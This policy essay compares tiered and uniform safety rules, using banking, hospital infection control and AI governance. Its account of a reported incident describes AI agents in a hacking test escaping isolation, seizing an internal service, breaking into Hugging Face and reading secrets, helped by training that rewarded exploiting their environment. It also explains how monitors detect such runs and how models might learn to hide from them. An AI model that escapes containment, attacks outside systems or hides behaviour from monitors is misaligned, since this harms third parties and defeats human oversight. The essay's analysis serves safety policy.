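Black and Baldwin divide low risks into four types. An "inherent" low risk could not cause intolerable harm even if someone managed it badly. A "net" low risk could, but good management prevents it. Either type can be stable or liable to change or accumulate before the next review. The AI examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from their work:

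| Type of low risk | Possible AI example |
|---|---|
| Inherent and stable | A spam filter |
| Net and stable | A capable model behind well-tested misuse filters |
| Inherent, but may change or accumulate | A chatbot that gives slightly wrong health advice to millions of people |
| Net, but may change or accumulate | A capable new model in an isolated test environment |

A risk that is low with safeguards in place is easy to mishandle. If a company relaxes a safeguard because the risk is low, the risk may no longer be low.

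### Cheap ways to watch the lower tiers

Black and Baldwin surveyed about a hundred field officers in 2010. Their agencies mostly used the same methods for low-risk sites as for high-risk ones, but less often or less intensively. Many officers said that changes in risk were very hard to spot and that they often learned of them from complaints.

The researchers list 22 tools that regulators can use for low risks, many of them cheap. Regulators can write general rules that apply without a licence, ask firms to certify themselves, inspect a few sites at random, or test the water downstream of many sites at once. They can also rely on inspections by other organisations. England's Environment Agency arranged to use reports from companies that already inspected pig and poultry farms for supermarkets. It cut its own visits from two a year to one every three years, while the companies visited annually.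 Britain's safety regulator, which inspected the average firm once every 14.5 years, got a fatal tractor accident written into a radio soap opera that farmers listen to.

Black and Baldwin choose among these tools by combining the four types of risk with four types of firm, which differ in how willing and able they are to comply. A willing and able firm gets light supervision for all four types of risk. An unwilling firm gets at least medium supervision, even for a risk that is inherently low and stable.

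This makes sense for farms but could be a mistake for AI developers. A competent, well-intentioned company can still be surprised by its own model, so its attitude is weaker evidence of safety than a farmer's.

The regulators tried the method on septic tanks in a workshop. Ireland had more than 300,000 of them, and most owners knew little about how their tank worked and rarely thought about it. Routine inspection was far too expensive, so the regulators favoured sampling water to find the worst areas, a few random checks, self-certification, publicity, and work with manufacturers on better tanks. They liked the method, but the workshop could not test whether it reduces pollution.

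An AI company could sample its lower-tier work in a similar way. If it reviews a random 1% of runs and 500 runs share a problem, it has a 99% chance of reviewing at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If only five runs have the problem, the chance is about 5%. Random checks can therefore find widespread problems but are likely to miss rare ones, which matters if a single run could be catastrophic.

### Silicon Valley Bank

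US banking rules are tiered by size. After the 2008 financial crisis, US law imposed stricter rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018 but let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed loosened many of those rules.

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and about 94% of its deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The government then guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading, although lawmakers had justified lighter rules for banks of this size partly by arguing that they were less dangerous to the financial system.

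Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the failure in April 2023. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the lighter rules and less assertive supervision had contributed. Under the earlier liquidity rule, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required amount of easily sold assets in December 2022, and about 17% short in February 2023.

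Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, drew a different lesson. She argued that the failure of banks with unusual business models did not justify heavier rules for a broad range of banks, and that supervisors had not made good use of their existing powers. Strong evidence supports her second point. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The Fed's 2022 stress test also assumed that interest rates would fall, so including the bank would probably not have exposed the problem. Barr accepted that stricter rules might not have prevented the failure.

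The bank's tier probably mattered most because it delayed closer supervision. The Fed moved the bank to its large-bank supervisors in early 2021, but they did not issue their first ratings under the stricter standards until August 2022, when interest rates were already rising fast. Earlier scrutiny would have given the bank more time to fix its problems while that was still cheap, but this would have helped only if supervisors had insisted on the fixes.

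### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on models its staff used internally and on reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models. It considered these the highest-risk activities because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

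OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, describes the earlier monitoring more narrowly, saying it focused more on coding by staff than on research. The two accounts differ on training runs, but neither lists capability tests among the monitoring priorities.

An internal research prototype did most of the hacking. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly ties the safeguards for a High model to release or large-scale internal use, so many of them may not have applied to the prototype.

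OpenAI ran both models without their usual safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. In Black and Baldwin's terms, such a test is at best a net low risk, meaning the risk stays low only while the isolation holds.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw unauthorised internet access by agents | It did not stop the activity |
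| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity from a hacking test | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | They took it offline, made repairs, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | It did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | It did not notice |
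| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to the cause | It stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and made the incident public |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected. It stopped all use of the prototype on 25 July, and Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena.

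METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages and found that about 700 of them took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### Was the problem coverage or response?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, which supports the view that the company had neglected a lower tier. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its detection after learning what to look for. But there were so many agents that a reviewer who read the records of a random 1% of them would almost certainly have found some of the messages.

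The tests also lacked a safeguard that is very easy to add. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its commercial products could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems in the same hacking test. A company can't measure a model's full hacking ability while filters are blocking hacking, but it can tell the model to stay inside the test. It should then check that the instruction does not lower the model's score on the legitimate task.

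The case for blaming OpenAI's response is at least as strong. An internal team saw unauthorised internet access more than six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. After the even more serious discovery on 5 July, staff fixed the flaws they had found but restarted the tests two days later, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI had repaired the software without dealing with the agents' tendency to attack it. More monitoring would have produced another warning, but OpenAI had not acted adequately on the earlier ones.

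Coverage and response are hard to separate completely. When a model is taking a hacking test, an alert about suspicious network activity can look like a sign that the test is working as intended. The same alert from a product used by customers would probably have worried the on-call staff more. If so, the belief that tests were relatively safe led OpenAI both to watch them less and to take the warnings less seriously.

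Neglect of a lower tier was one of several causes, and some of the others had little to do with tiers. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. In addition, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and set rules for when staff must pause an activity. The pause rules may matter more. Black and Baldwin deliberately left out formal enforcement, and most of their tools help a regulator find problems or encourage compliance. A company also needs to decide in advance who can stop a lower-tier activity and on what evidence, because the person on call may otherwise assume that a low-risk activity should continue.

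### Does EU law cover models used only in research?

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, such as reporting serious incidents, apply once a model is on the market, and the prototype was never put on the market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model's release.

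The exclusion may have limits. OpenAI sells Sol, so a regulator could argue that the company's duties for that model extend to internal tests. The Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the compute threshold, which can happen before release. Lawmakers therefore did not mean to ignore unreleased models entirely. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and OpenAI had not planned to test anything on Hugging Face.

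These arguments are weakest for the prototype, which did most of the damage. A law that applied to Sol but exempted the prototype would not cover the more important part of the incident.

Exempting research makes sense because a university laboratory should not have to complete a regulator's paperwork before every experiment. But the exemption is based on why a developer runs a model, even though the harm to Hugging Face depended on what the models could do and access. Lawmakers could keep most of the exemption and still require a report whenever a model above the compute threshold seriously harms someone outside the company. This would add very little work for researchers whose experiments stay in the laboratory.

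### Biological tools below the compute thresholds

Training compute is an especially poor proxy for the risk of biological tools, which are specialised models that predict or design things such as proteins and genes. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that policies written with chatbots in mind, such as reporting rules for models trained with very large amounts of compute, may do little to address the risks of these tools.

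Biological AI models for which developers' figures are available used between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ operations, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. The top of that range is a tenth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered only the largest. If Epoch AI is right that progress in biological models depends more on data than on compute, lowering the threshold further would not help much.

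RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, sorted AI biological tools by what they can do and how easily people can get them. They found 1,131 tools, shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier, and assessed 57. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 tools Red, the highest level of concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus escape immunity.

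The 13 Red tools are 23% of those assessed, but the researchers looked for advanced and varied tools, so the share among all biological tools is probably much lower. It would be about 1% if none of the unassessed tools deserved a Red rating. Such a low share is a good reason to sort these tools, since strong safeguards on all of them would mostly burden harmless research. A compute threshold would put nearly all of them in the same low tier, which is a reason to sort them by ability instead.

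Few biological tools have any safeguards. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. Epoch AI's newer database has 1,196 models released since September 2024, and 3.2% of them have documented safeguards. More than half of the models with safeguards are general-purpose chatbot models from the leading companies. Among the specialised biological models, only 1.4%, or about 17 models, have them.

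These figures do not prove neglect. Most of the models may need no safeguards. Epoch AI also used AI to read most of the papers, and the papers might not mention every precaution. Knowing how many of the 13 Red tools have working safeguards would be more useful. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, reports that over 60% of the Red tools are open source, and users can often remove safeguards from open-source tools.

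The danger these tools pose is still disputed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the published research and concluded that neither chatbots nor biological tools posed an immediate risk at the time. Since then, scientists have used AI to design complete viral genomes and turned them into working viruses, though ones that infect only bacteria. This is a real advance in design, but it doesn't show that someone without a laboratory and years of training could make a dangerous human virus.

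A tool can also become riskier without changing. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that general-purpose AI agents can already choose and operate some biological tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. A tool that only specialists could use when RAND assessed it might therefore be usable by many more people a year later.

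Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before RAND did its research, so a single assessment goes out of date quickly. RAND is building an observatory to search for new tools and update the ratings, and a calculator developers can use to assess their own tools. The best time to use the calculator is before release, while the developer can still restrict access.

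## Where uniform protection has been tried

Hospitals have run the most direct tests of uniform protection. A patient can carry a dangerous microbe without showing signs, so a hospital must either look for carriers or take precautions with everyone. Researchers have randomly assigned these policies to hospitals and counted the infections that followed. No AI company appears to have tested its safeguards this way.

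### Blood precautions for every patient

In the early 1980s, American hospitals took special precautions with blood only if they knew or suspected that a patient had a bloodborne infection. The main danger to staff was hepatitis B. *Universal pandemic precautions* (Weber, Babcock and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of 17,000 new infections among health workers in 1983.

HIV made sorting patients by suspected infection look much less reliable. A person with HIV can feel healthy for years. Doctors had no test for it until 1985, and the early tests could miss a recent infection. Emergency staff often had to touch a patient's blood before a test result arrived.

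*Factors influencing nurses' compliance with Standard Precautions* explains that in 1987 the CDC recommended "universal precautions", under which staff treat every patient as potentially infectious. Staff now wear gloves whenever they expect contact with any body fluid except sweat. Sorting patients had a poor catch rate, a miss could be fatal, and gloves were cheap. In the cost model, all three favour uniform protection.

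Infections among staff became much rarer. *Occupationally Acquired HIV Infection Among Health Care Workers* (Joyce, Kuhar and Brooks, 2015) reports 58 confirmed and 150 possible cases of US health workers catching HIV at work between 1985 and 2013, with only one confirmed case after 1999. But hospitals also introduced hepatitis B vaccination, drugs to take after exposure, and safer needles. Nobody ran a controlled trial, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the uniform precautions.

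Studies have also found low compliance among nurses, so precautions meant for every patient were not always applied, and they offer no protection when staff skip them.

Hospitals still sort patients to some extent. In the mid-1990s the CDC made universal precautions part of a broader set of "standard precautions" for all patients, and kept extra measures for those with infections that spread by touch, droplets or air. Standard precautions are therefore a common minimum, much like the WHO's core requirements for laboratories.

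### Treating every patient in intensive care

MRSA (methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*) is a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics. People can carry it harmlessly in the nose or on the skin, but it can kill if it enters the blood through a wound or a medical tube. Hospitals can try to remove it by "decolonisation", which here means putting an antibiotic ointment, mupirocin, in the patient's nose and washing the patient daily with an antiseptic, chlorhexidine.

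Huang, Septimus and colleagues (2013), in *Targeted versus Universal Decolonization to Prevent ICU Infection*, compared three policies in a trial known as REDUCE MRSA. It covered 74,256 patients in 74 adult intensive care units at 43 American hospitals. The researchers randomised whole hospitals instead of individual patients, since removing bacteria from one patient can also protect the patient in the next bed. They then compared each group's infection rates with its own rates before the trial:

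| Policy | What staff did | Change in MRSA found in patients' clinical samples | Change in bloodstream infections from any microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening and isolation | Tested every patient and isolated carriers | −8% | −1% |
| Targeted treatment | Tested every patient, then isolated and decolonised carriers | −25% | −22% |
| Universal treatment | Decolonised every patient without testing | −37% | −44% |

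Differences this large between the groups would rarely arise by chance. Hospitals had to treat 54 patients to prevent one bloodstream infection, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The only side effect was mild skin irritation in seven patients.

Universal treatment did especially well against bloodstream infections in general because the screening looked only for MRSA. Under the targeted policy, a patient with other dangerous bacteria could correctly test negative for MRSA and get no treatment. Edmond and Wenzel made a similar point in an editorial quoted in CIDRAP's *Large study finds no need for ICU MRSA screening*, where they hoped the result would encourage measures that work against many microbes at once, including ones that have not appeared yet. In the same way, an AI developer that sorts models only by the dangers it has thresholds for can miss other dangers.

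Universal treatment's advantage over targeted treatment may be smaller than the table suggests. The universal group included three of the four hospitals that transplanted bone marrow and organs, and it started with more infections. Its bloodstream infections fell from 6.1 to 3.6 per 1,000 patient-days, while the targeted group's fell from 4.8 to 3.7, so the two groups finished at almost the same rate. Sicker patients may have had more to gain from treatment, or the universal group's starting rate may have been unusually high and partly returned to normal on its own. There is stronger evidence that decolonising everyone works better than screening and isolation.

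Universal treatment also avoided the cost of screening patients, which *Patient Isolation Precautions* puts at about $50 each. If a tenth of patients carry MRSA and treatment costs *t* dollars, targeted treatment costs 50 + 0.1*t* per patient and universal treatment costs *t*. Targeting is cheaper only if *t* is more than about $56, and including the costs of isolation and of the extra infections would raise that threshold. A later analysis found that universal treatment in intensive care saved American hospitals money overall.

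The most worrying drawback of using an antibiotic on everyone is that it gives bacteria more chances to evolve resistance, and the patients harmed as a result may arrive years later. The trial did not measure resistance to mupirocin. Hospitals could use iodophor, an antiseptic, instead, but *137 Hospital Cluster-Randomized Trial of Mupirocin-Chlorhexidine vs Iodophor-Chlorhexidine for Universal Decolonization* (Huang, Septimus and colleagues, 2021) found that mupirocin worked better against *S. aureus*.

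"Universal" in the 2013 trial meant every patient in intensive care. Hospitals had already sorted these patients by how ill they were, at no extra cost. A later trial, ABATE, tested universal decolonisation on ordinary wards, with more than 500,000 patients in 53 hospitals. *Universal vs Targeted Chlorhexidine Bathing and Nasal Decolonization in Hospitalized Patients* reports that it had no significant effect on bloodstream infections overall. Patients with devices such as tubes into large veins seemed to benefit, but the researchers looked at this group only after the trial, so this evidence is weaker.

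The two trials fit the cost model fairly well. In intensive care, enough patients are at risk that treating everyone is worthwhile. On ordinary wards, most patients have little to gain, and a hospital would probably do better to treat only those with devices. Staff can identify these patients at a glance, which is much cheaper than a laboratory test.

### Gloves and gowns for every patient

A second trial from the same year had a less encouraging result. *Universal glove and gown use and acquisition of antibiotic-resistant bacteria* (Harris and colleagues, 2013) studied 26,180 patients in 20 American intensive care units. In half of the units, staff had to wear gloves and gowns to enter any patient's room. In the other half, they followed the usual practice of wearing them only for patients known to carry resistant bacteria.

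The main outcome was how often patients acquired MRSA or VRE, a resistant gut bacterium. The estimated effect of the universal policy was 1.71 fewer cases per 1,000 patient-days, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6.15 fewer to 2.73 more, so the result is consistent with a useful benefit, no effect or slight harm. VRE did not fall, while MRSA fell by 40.2% in the universal units and by 15% in the others. That difference in MRSA was a secondary result and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

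*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* counts the trial as a "medical reversal", meaning evidence against an established practice. That label seems too strong, given how wide the interval is. *Contact precautions for the control of endemic pathogens* also points out that the trial was too small to measure infections, which matter more to patients than whether they carry a bacterium.

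The gowns also led staff to visit patients less often (4.28 times an hour, compared with 5.24) but to clean their hands more often when leaving the room (78% of the time, compared with 63%). Fewer visits might have led to worse care, but the trial found no increase in harmful events.

The safeguards probably explain much of the difference between the two trials. Decolonisation removes the bacteria, including those that could infect the patient who carries them, and a nurse washes the patient once a day. Gloves and gowns block only one route between patients, and staff must use them correctly on every visit. At 4.28 visits an hour, staff have more than 100 chances a day to make a mistake with each patient.

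Applying a safeguard to everyone does not make it stronger, so an AI developer should check how well it works in the top tier, and whether it depends on people doing something correctly many times a day, before extending it to the other tiers.

### Monitoring every run that uses tools

The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026 is probably the closest a leading AI company has come to universal precautions. It replaced the company's earlier focus on the riskiest workloads.

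The new system first uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and read the model's actions, the events leading up to them and any available reasoning. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning.

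If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Requiring a reason to continue might have made a difference in June, when on-call staff saw a warning about a hacking test and let the test go on.

The monitoring still varies by model:

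| Model | Reinforcement learning and tests that use tools | All other use with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable than Sol | Not required | Not required |
| At least as capable as Sol | Required | Not required |
| Astra | Required | Required |

Everything in a "required" cell gets the same monitoring, but someone still has to decide which row a new model belongs in. The strictest security rules apply to Astra and to hacking-related work by any model. OpenAI's policy therefore still uses tiers, but they are much wider than before. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also divides safeguards by stage in its section titles, with isolated environments for research, close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse for public release.

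OpenAI's estimate of a 20% overhead is rough because the overhead varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the figure reflects internal research. The 20% applies only to the monitored work, so if that work took up a quarter of the computing power OpenAI uses to run models, the monitoring would add 5% to the total.

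Checking in stages keeps the cost down. An investigator as large as the model it watches might cost as much to run as the model itself, so using one on everything could double the total cost. If the detectors cost almost nothing and pass on a fifth of the activity, the same investigator adds about 20%. OpenAI applies light protection to everything, then uses the results of the first check to decide what needs more scrutiny. This is usually better than sorting by a model's reputation, because a run that everyone believed was safe can still set off the detectors.

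Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the new system catches. The company could measure this by planting harmless imitations of bad behaviour in randomly chosen runs and counting how many set off an alarm. Publishing the result would give outsiders something closer to the hospital evidence.

### Misuse filters that cost almost nothing

If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run a model, a developer has good reason to be selective about what it monitors. But that overhead can fall quickly, as it did with Anthropic's misuse classifiers. The first generation, which Anthropic described in early 2025, added 23.7% to the computing power needed and caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of real users' requests. The January 2026 version added about 1%, and the refusal rate was 0.05%.

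Much of the saving came from reusing information the model had already produced. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) explains that a separate language model can catch jailbreaks well but might double the cost of answering a question. A "probe" is a much smaller classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. The model computes that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. Anthropic runs a cheap check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier.

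Out of a million harmless conversations, the first version would wrongly refuse about 3,800 and the second about 500. A developer that had left the first filter off most of its products to avoid annoying customers would have much less reason to leave off the second.

The lower cost also makes a filter worth using where danger is rarer. If the first filter was worth running wherever at least one conversation in 10,000 was dangerous, a filter that costs about a 24th as much is worth running at one in 240,000. At that point, working out which products need the filter may cost more than running it on all of them, much as MRSA screening could cost more than the treatment.

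But these classifiers cover a narrow set of dangers, mainly chemical and biological weapons. Ten filters for ten dangers, each wrongly refusing a different 0.05% of requests, would together refuse 0.5%, more than the first version did. A filter with little overhead can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its own.

### Small developers, blocked work and too many alarms

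eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* objects that a 20% overhead will make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. A proportional cost is not the biggest problem for small companies, though, since one that runs a tenth as much computation pays a tenth as much for monitoring. Fixed costs hurt them more. Keeping one person on call for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time staff, and doing so in three teams, as OpenAI's rule seems to require, takes about 13. OpenAI can afford that easily, but a start-up with 30 employees can't.

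Small developers could reduce the fixed cost by renting monitoring from a cloud provider or using detectors that a larger company has published. If they can't do either, there is a good case for exempting developers whose models are far behind the frontier, but not a small company with a frontier model.

Uniform safeguards also block legitimate work. OpenAI said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and some of the delayed work was meant to make models safer. A filter on hacking requests can block defenders, who may ask for the same thing as attackers. If a hospital's security team can't get help finding a flaw in its own network, an attacker may find it first. Developers therefore exempt trusted users, but then they must again sort users by risk and will sometimes get it wrong.

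The most serious objection is that staff who spend their days dismissing false alarms may well dismiss a real one too. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 runs a day, one of which is dangerous, and its system raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. Staff will get about 100 false alarms for every real one, and checking them at half an hour each will take about 50 hours of work a day.

The company could monitor only the riskiest 10,000 runs and get about ten false alarms a day, but it would miss the dangerous run if it was among the other 90,000. Reducing the false alarm rate is better, if possible. Adding stages helps because a capable investigator can discard most of the detectors' mistakes before anyone is paged. If false alarms remain common, uniform monitoring can be worse than monitoring a well-chosen part of the work properly.

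Training a model to avoid setting off detectors may teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it, much as antibiotic use can select for resistant bacteria. This risk grows if the same detectors monitor every run and also influence training, so a developer should keep some detectors out of training entirely.

### A floor, with random checks and gradual steps above it

These objections mostly concern expensive or disruptive safeguards. A common floor avoids them by including only safeguards that are cheap enough for everyone and leaving the rest to the higher tiers. For an AI company, the floor might consist of records of every model's tool use, an inexpensive detector, and a rule about who can stop a run. Human review and stricter isolation could stay in the upper tiers. The REDUCE MRSA result suggests prioritizing safeguards that work against many dangers, because people assign tiers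 based on the dangers they already know about.

Random checks can show whether the tiers above the floor are working. Suppose an EU authority examines 300 systems chosen at random from the register of systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk rules. If all 300 exemptions are correct, the authority can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the exemptions in the register are wrong (since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). If 30 are wrong, the true share is probably close to 10%, and the authority has a reason to tighten the rules. Lawmakers would learn more from either result than from a hundred complaints, because complaints come only from people who suspect a problem. Providers also couldn't predict which exemptions the authority would check.

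Another way to soften the line between tiers is to raise obligations gradually. In the earlier example of threshold gaming, costs jumped by $5 million at the line, so a company had a reason to stop there if it would otherwise have passed the line by less than $50 million. If the same duties arrived in five well-separated steps of $1 million, a company would stop at a step only if it expected to pass that step by less than $10 million. Companies would have a reason to stop more often, but they would give up much less growth each time.

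METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy that developers can adapt, applies this idea to capability. A developer whose models are behind the frontier starts with cheap preliminary tests. The template sets separate thresholds for general capability, early signs of a hazard and the hazardous abilities themselves, so that a company does not need a full frontier safety programme from the start. Anthropic similarly suggests that, for automated AI research, earlier thresholds that are easier to measure could trigger weaker versions of the same safeguards. These would already have been useful, given how much trouble the company has had with its existing threshold.

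Each added step gives people another threshold to measure and argue about, and a company that can barely tell whether a model exceeds one threshold won't find it easier to place the model among five. Gradual steps work best when they are based on something people can measure well, such as revenue or the number of users.

### Rules for the developer instead of the model

California and New York apply their heavier duties, including the safety framework, to companies. California's law requires the framework to cover models the company uses only internally, as well as those it releases. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

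Rules that apply to the developer suit dangers that come from how a company works. A rule triggered by a product launch would not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. A rule for the developer can require every team to report unauthorised behaviour, whatever the model's name or purpose. An auditor can also examine one set of procedures instead of a new one for every release.

The disadvantage is that a developer's size may not match the danger its models pose. A large developer might have the same duties for a harmless translation model as for a dangerous one, unless it sorts its models itself. A start-up with a dangerous model would escape those duties unless the law also used capability tests to assign the heavier tier. Adding those tests would bring back some of their uncertainty, but only for companies below the revenue line.

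Company-wide rules can also cover staff. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can largely automate AI research, every developer in the industry should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not do much to cause a catastrophe. This would probably mean restricting everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard on its own, and its current ASL-3 security standard excludes some insiders. The recommendation still makes sense, because staff with the most access could do the most damage, and a company will find it awkward to sort its senior employees by how much it trusts them.

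### Safety cases before every frontier training run

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. The requirement is uniform, since every system in scope needs a case, but the content depends on the risk. For a weak model, the developer might argue only that it can't do anything dangerous, while for a stronger one the developer would have to show that its monitoring and isolation work.

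OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. The documents would at first fall short of full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", because new abilities keep appearing and make the arguments less rigorous than those for an aircraft.

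The timing is better than waiting for release, since the Hugging Face incident happened during testing and a model can be dangerous before training ends. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context, and during training nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. A developer can argue convincingly about how the model is contained or about its current version, but an argument about the finished model will be partly a forecast. Writing a new case at intervals during the run would help, particularly if the developer states beforehand which results would invalidate the previous one.

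Developers can also come to treat a requirement that applies to every run as mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. AI developers could easily make the same assumption about a training run that resembles the previous one.

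There may also be too few people to check the arguments. If a developer starts 50 frontier runs a year and a careful review takes two experts a month, the reviews need more than eight full-time experts, and few people outside the companies have the knowledge to do them. Anthropic suggests letting one analysis cover a broad category of models. This would save a lot of work, but a model just outside the category would need a new argument, so a developer would have an incentive to draw the boundary widely.

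### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

All these designs are harder to maintain if a competitor can ignore them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI developers to agree on common limits and promise not to cross them (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The limits would stay in place until developers understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools for monitoring them. Developers would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims.

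Pachocki would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Lower perplexity is better: a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI published scores for its own models for the first time. The scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest. Ordinary perplexity can't be less than 1, so these figures must use another scale, such as a logarithm.

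Perplexity has some advantages over training compute. It improves when a developer finds a more efficient method or better data, so a company couldn't stay within the limit just by reaching the same ability with less computation. A developer can also measure it early in training, before the model is good enough for most tests of dangerous abilities.

The score mainly reflects what a model learns from predicting text. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions, so two models with the same score might be as different as an ordinary assistant and the persistent prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. The score also depends on the text the developer tests with. A company that wanted a worse score could leave similar text out of training, so the companies would need an independent body to choose the test text and keep it secret. Assessments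 will have to rely heavily on the "other measurements" as well.

At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out a broader version in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its principles include "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. This tier scheme would apply the same rules to every developer, and its thresholds would cover development as well as product releases.

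In a short commentary that shares OpenAI's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is fair so far, because Pachocki gave no figure or start date for the first limit, and companies could keep raising an "evolving" limit whenever they approached it. The demand for safeguards could still slow developers down if someone else decides when the safeguards are sufficient.

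OpenAI has asked governments to establish shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop, and says meeting them should take priority over faster progress. This would be a better way to settle who decides than a promise between competitors. The first limit should ideally be a little beyond today's best models. A limit far beyond them would have no effect for years, and companies that had already passed a lower one would have a strong reason to reject it. Developers could agree on the first limit now, while they are still unsure who will reach it first.
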